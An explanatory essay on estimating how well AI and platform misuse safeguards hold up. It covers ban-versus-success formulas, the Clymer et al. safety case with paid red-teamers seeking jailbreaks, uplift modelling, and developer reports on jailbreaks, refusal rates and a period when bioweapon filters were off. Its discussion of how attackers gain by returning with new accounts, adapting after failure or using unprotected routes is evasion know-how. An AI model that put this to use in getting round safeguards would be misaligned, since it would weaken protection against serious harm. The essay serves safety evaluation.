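Someone whose post comes down can try again, unless the platform bans them first. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, ends in a ban with probability d, and otherwise changes nothing. The person keeps trying until one or the other happens. The chance of success before a ban is:

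s ÷ (s + d)

If the success rate s is 10% and the ban rate d is 5%, the person has a 67% chance of eventually succeeding. If d is 30%, the chance falls to 25%. The chance depends only on the ratio of s to d, so doubling the ban rate lowers it as much as halving the success rate.

Human review can account for the whole difference between those two results. Suppose the software flags 40% of attempts on both platforms, so that a machine-only test would give them the same score. If reviewers ban the user in three-quarters of the flagged cases on one platform and one-eighth on the other, d is 30% on the first and 5% on the second.

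Several things make the formula too optimistic:

- **New accounts.** A banned person may return, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. With a 25% chance of success per account, someone who can open three accounts has a 58% chance.
- **Slow review.** If the person makes five more attempts while a reviewer gets round to the ban, the chance of success rises from 25% to 56%.
- **Changed behaviour.** People learn from failure. If s doubles to 20% and d halves to 15%, the chance becomes 57%.

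Behaviour can also change in the platform's favour, since some people give up after one removal. The estimate depends too on how much success rates vary between people. Suppose half of people succeed on 19% of attempts and half on 1%, for an average of 10%. With d at 5%, 48% of people succeed before a ban, compared with 67% if everyone had the same 10% success rate.

Some harms require many successes. If a person needs ten and each is as hard as the last, a 67% chance of one success before a ban becomes a 2% chance of ten. But if the method that worked once keeps working, the chance of ten stays close to 67%. An estimate for such a harm therefore depends on whether a success can be repeated, which a simple success rate does not measure.

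### The same estimate for a privacy tool

A person who alters photos to avoid face recognition wants to get through. An investigator's search identifies them only if the software lists their face and the investigator picks it out. Somebody may also recognise them without any software. Write a for the chance that the software lists them, v for the chance that the investigator then picks them, and h for the chance that somebody else recognises them. The chance that they stay unidentified is:

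(1 − a × v) × (1 − h)

Suppose a test shows that the software still has a 20% chance of listing the right person when the tool is used. The person's protection also depends on whether the investigator picks the listed face and whether somebody else recognises them, so it isn't simply 80%. If the investigator picks the listed face 70% of the time and there is a 30% chance that somebody else recognises the person, protection is 60%. If the chance of recognition is 60%, protection is 34%.

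If there is also a 25% chance that the searcher has newer software that lists the person 95% of the time, protection falls from 60% to 51%. Running the same search five times wouldn't reduce protection much further, because the same software and photos will mostly give the same result, but a new photo or witness is a separate risk.

In this calculation, the investigator's mistakes raise the estimated protection for the tool's user, but when the investigator picks the wrong face, a stranger suffers the consequences.

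### From testers' effort to real-world risk

For some harms, the effort an attacker must make is more informative than the chance of success on one attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could use that effort to estimate risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

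The developer starts with a set of harmful requests written by experts on the threat. A red team, a group paid to try to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get useful answers to these requests. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve that relates hours of effort to requests fulfilled.

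The developer tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty, because actual bans would waste their time and make the results erratic. A separate team works out the size of the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't try.

An "uplift model" then converts the extra time into risk. Write n for the number of people who attempt the harm each year, D for the damage from a success, p(t) for the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) for how the time people are willing to spend is distributed. The expected annual damage is:

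n × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards make each step of the project slower but no less useful, so people take longer to reach a given chance of success. The developer calculates the expected damage with the protected assistant and subtracts the expected damage with no assistant.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 people a year attempt a harmful project, and anyone who spends enough time on it succeeds. Without the assistant, the project takes 40 weeks, and two people are willing to spend that long. An assistant without safeguards cuts the time to 10 weeks, which 30 people are willing to spend. If safeguards add 20 weeks, the project takes 30 weeks and four people finish it. The safeguards therefore reduce the number of extra successes due to the assistant from 28 a year to two.

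Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. One such assumption is that the number of attempts stays fixed, which seems doubtful because more people might try if they had a capable assistant. Another is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. In their example, a person reviews the most serious incidents and reports users to the authorities, but the model has no input for how accurate the reviewer is or whether the police respond. This may make the estimate too pessimistic, because an arrest stops someone more reliably than a delay does.

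Testers also need a reason to succeed, because a red team that is bored or has a conflict of interest would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The developer therefore pays testers for defeating the safeguards, gives them no shares in the company, and drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

### How quickly the developer must respond

Safeguards can weaken after release because many more people look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. So the developer in the example keeps testing and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month of finding it.

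To check whether a one-month response is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, risk crossed the limit three months after the failure, because people still needed time to finish their projects. The developer's month starts only when it notices the failure, so it has about two months to notice.

The one-month figure is a placeholder, and the paper describes the whole model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also excludes harms that somebody could carry out within days, for which a developer can't rely on catching up later.

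### What the UK institute asks for

The UK government's AI Security Institute, some of whose staff co-wrote the safety case, had already set out more general advice. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers out and those that keep the other safeguards working.
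3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute also sees value in showing the justification to outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version. It accepts tests of the whole set of safeguards or of individual parts, so a developer could follow the steps without ever testing the reviewers and the software together. The requirement to state assumptions is more useful here, because a developer who has to write "we assume reviewers confirm 90% of flags" will at least know that nobody has checked that figure.

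### Estimates in practice

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, used much of this reasoning in a risk report published in February 2026. The report covers the risk that Anthropic's models help non-experts make known biological or chemical weapons. Software checks requests and answers in real time and blocks dangerous ones. The company had earlier forecast that highly effective, publicly known jailbreaks covering the whole subject would be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

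That forecast lets us estimate how long a project would take. A project that needs the assistant's help on 30 separate days would take about 150 days if help is available one day in five, and about 300 if it is available one day in ten. But a person who could get everything they needed in one session would only have to wait for the next day when help is available. Anthropic expects attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and says it is less confident in its safeguards if that is wrong.

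The report also compares the forecast with experience. Over more than six months, the company learned of no public jailbreak of this kind. Each month, over 100 outside testers were active, with rewards of up to $45,000. They and other testers found some jailbreaks privately, and these took longer to fix than the company had hoped. The company rated the risk "very low but not negligible".

Six months later, Anthropic lowered its confidence for a reason that none of those tests covered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled logging. Anthropic now says the February rating should have been "low".

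Estimating real-world protection also requires knowing coverage, the share of traffic that passes through the safeguard. The share of all violations that the detector flags is its recall multiplied by coverage. If the detector flags 90% of the violations that reach it and reviewers confirm 90% of those, 19% of violations get through with full coverage and 27% with 90% coverage. More will get through if attackers can choose the unprotected route.

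Anthropic used one of its models to search the old conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This result is reassuring about the flagged conversations, but the 30 transcripts weren't a random sample of the unflagged ones, so they can't show what the search missed.

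*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, addresses the coverage problem by recommending that companies report results for each major way they offer a model. It also notes that current evaluations mostly test the model's own safeguards and leave out measures such as access controls and monitoring after release.

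OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra show how much safeguards outside the model can matter. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. The company also uses separate classifiers, later detection and stricter treatment of risky accounts. If every failure to refuse counted as a success, a user who kept trying with a 5% chance of a ban per attempt would succeed before being banned 63% of the time. With a 30% chance of a ban, that would fall to 22%.

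Other researchers have been more cautious about the final step. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, calls the refusal rate too coarse a measure and makes no claim that safeguards reduce biological risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does estimate damage from ransomware attacks on smaller companies, but its high estimate for current AI is about 200 times its low one. The central estimate less than doubles when current AI is replaced by models that solve every task in the paper's benchmarks, so the uncertainty is far larger than the effect being studied.

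| Work | Measured | Assumed or not measured |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Jailbreaks found by testers or known publicly | How long attackers need help; that the filters covered all relevant traffic |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Share of test requests refused | What the refusal rate means for harm once the other safeguards act |
| *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* | Benchmark results under different kinds of access | Real-world outcome |
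| *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* | Scores on two benchmarks | How those scores affect attacks and damage, as estimated by language models playing experts |

### Trials of the full system

The best way to replace these assumptions with measurements is to send test items through the working system without telling reviewers which ones they are. On a platform, testers could post a random mixture of altered and unaltered violations from ordinary-looking accounts. The platform would record whether the detector flagged each post, how long the post waited for review, what the reviewer decided and whether anyone acted on the decision. The difference in outcomes between the two groups would show how much the alterations help violations evade the whole system.

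Reviewers who know that a test is under way will probably look harder than usual. The company can tell them in advance that it will run tests during the year, without saying when. A small group outside the review team has to know which items are tests, so that if reviewers confirm one, the group can stop it before it reaches the police or a real person loses their account.

About 230 altered posts would be enough to measure an 82% get-through rate to within five percentage points. But only about 46 of those would reach a reviewer, so a reviewer recall of 90% could be measured only to within about nine points. To measure recall more precisely, the platform can add more posts of a kind that the detector is known to flag, provided it leaves them out of the overall get-through rate.

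Hiding the test posts from the public prevents harm, but it also prevents users from reporting them. The platform can estimate how often users report violations separately, using real violations that its detector missed. As with seeded test items, some material is too harmful to use.

If the trial finds that 95% of altered posts get through instead of the 82% the formula predicted, the records will show where the prediction failed. Perhaps reviewers confirmed only a quarter of the flags, or they confirmed most of them but nobody removed the posts.

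### Comparison with real incidents

Some real incidents involve attackers whom no tester anticipated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Anthropic found an actor linked to Iran using Claude to recommend US naval targets. The company banned the account, built new detections and told the authorities, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*.

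Cases like this can supply realistic values for the formulas. A company can work out how many attempts the user made before the first flag, how long the ban took and whether the user came back. However, these records cover only users the company caught, so on their own they would make detection look faster and more reliable than it is.

Incidents that others discovered are more useful for estimating recall. Suppose the police, working from other evidence, identify 40 people who used a service to plan a crime, and the company finds that it had already flagged ten of them. Its recall for such cases is about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 41%. If the company had also confirmed 100 such cases on its own, the total number of cases would be around 400.

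This estimate works only if the police are no more likely to find people the company flags than people it misses. If the police learned of some cases from the company's referrals, or if careless criminals are easy for both to catch, the true recall is lower than estimated and the true total is higher.
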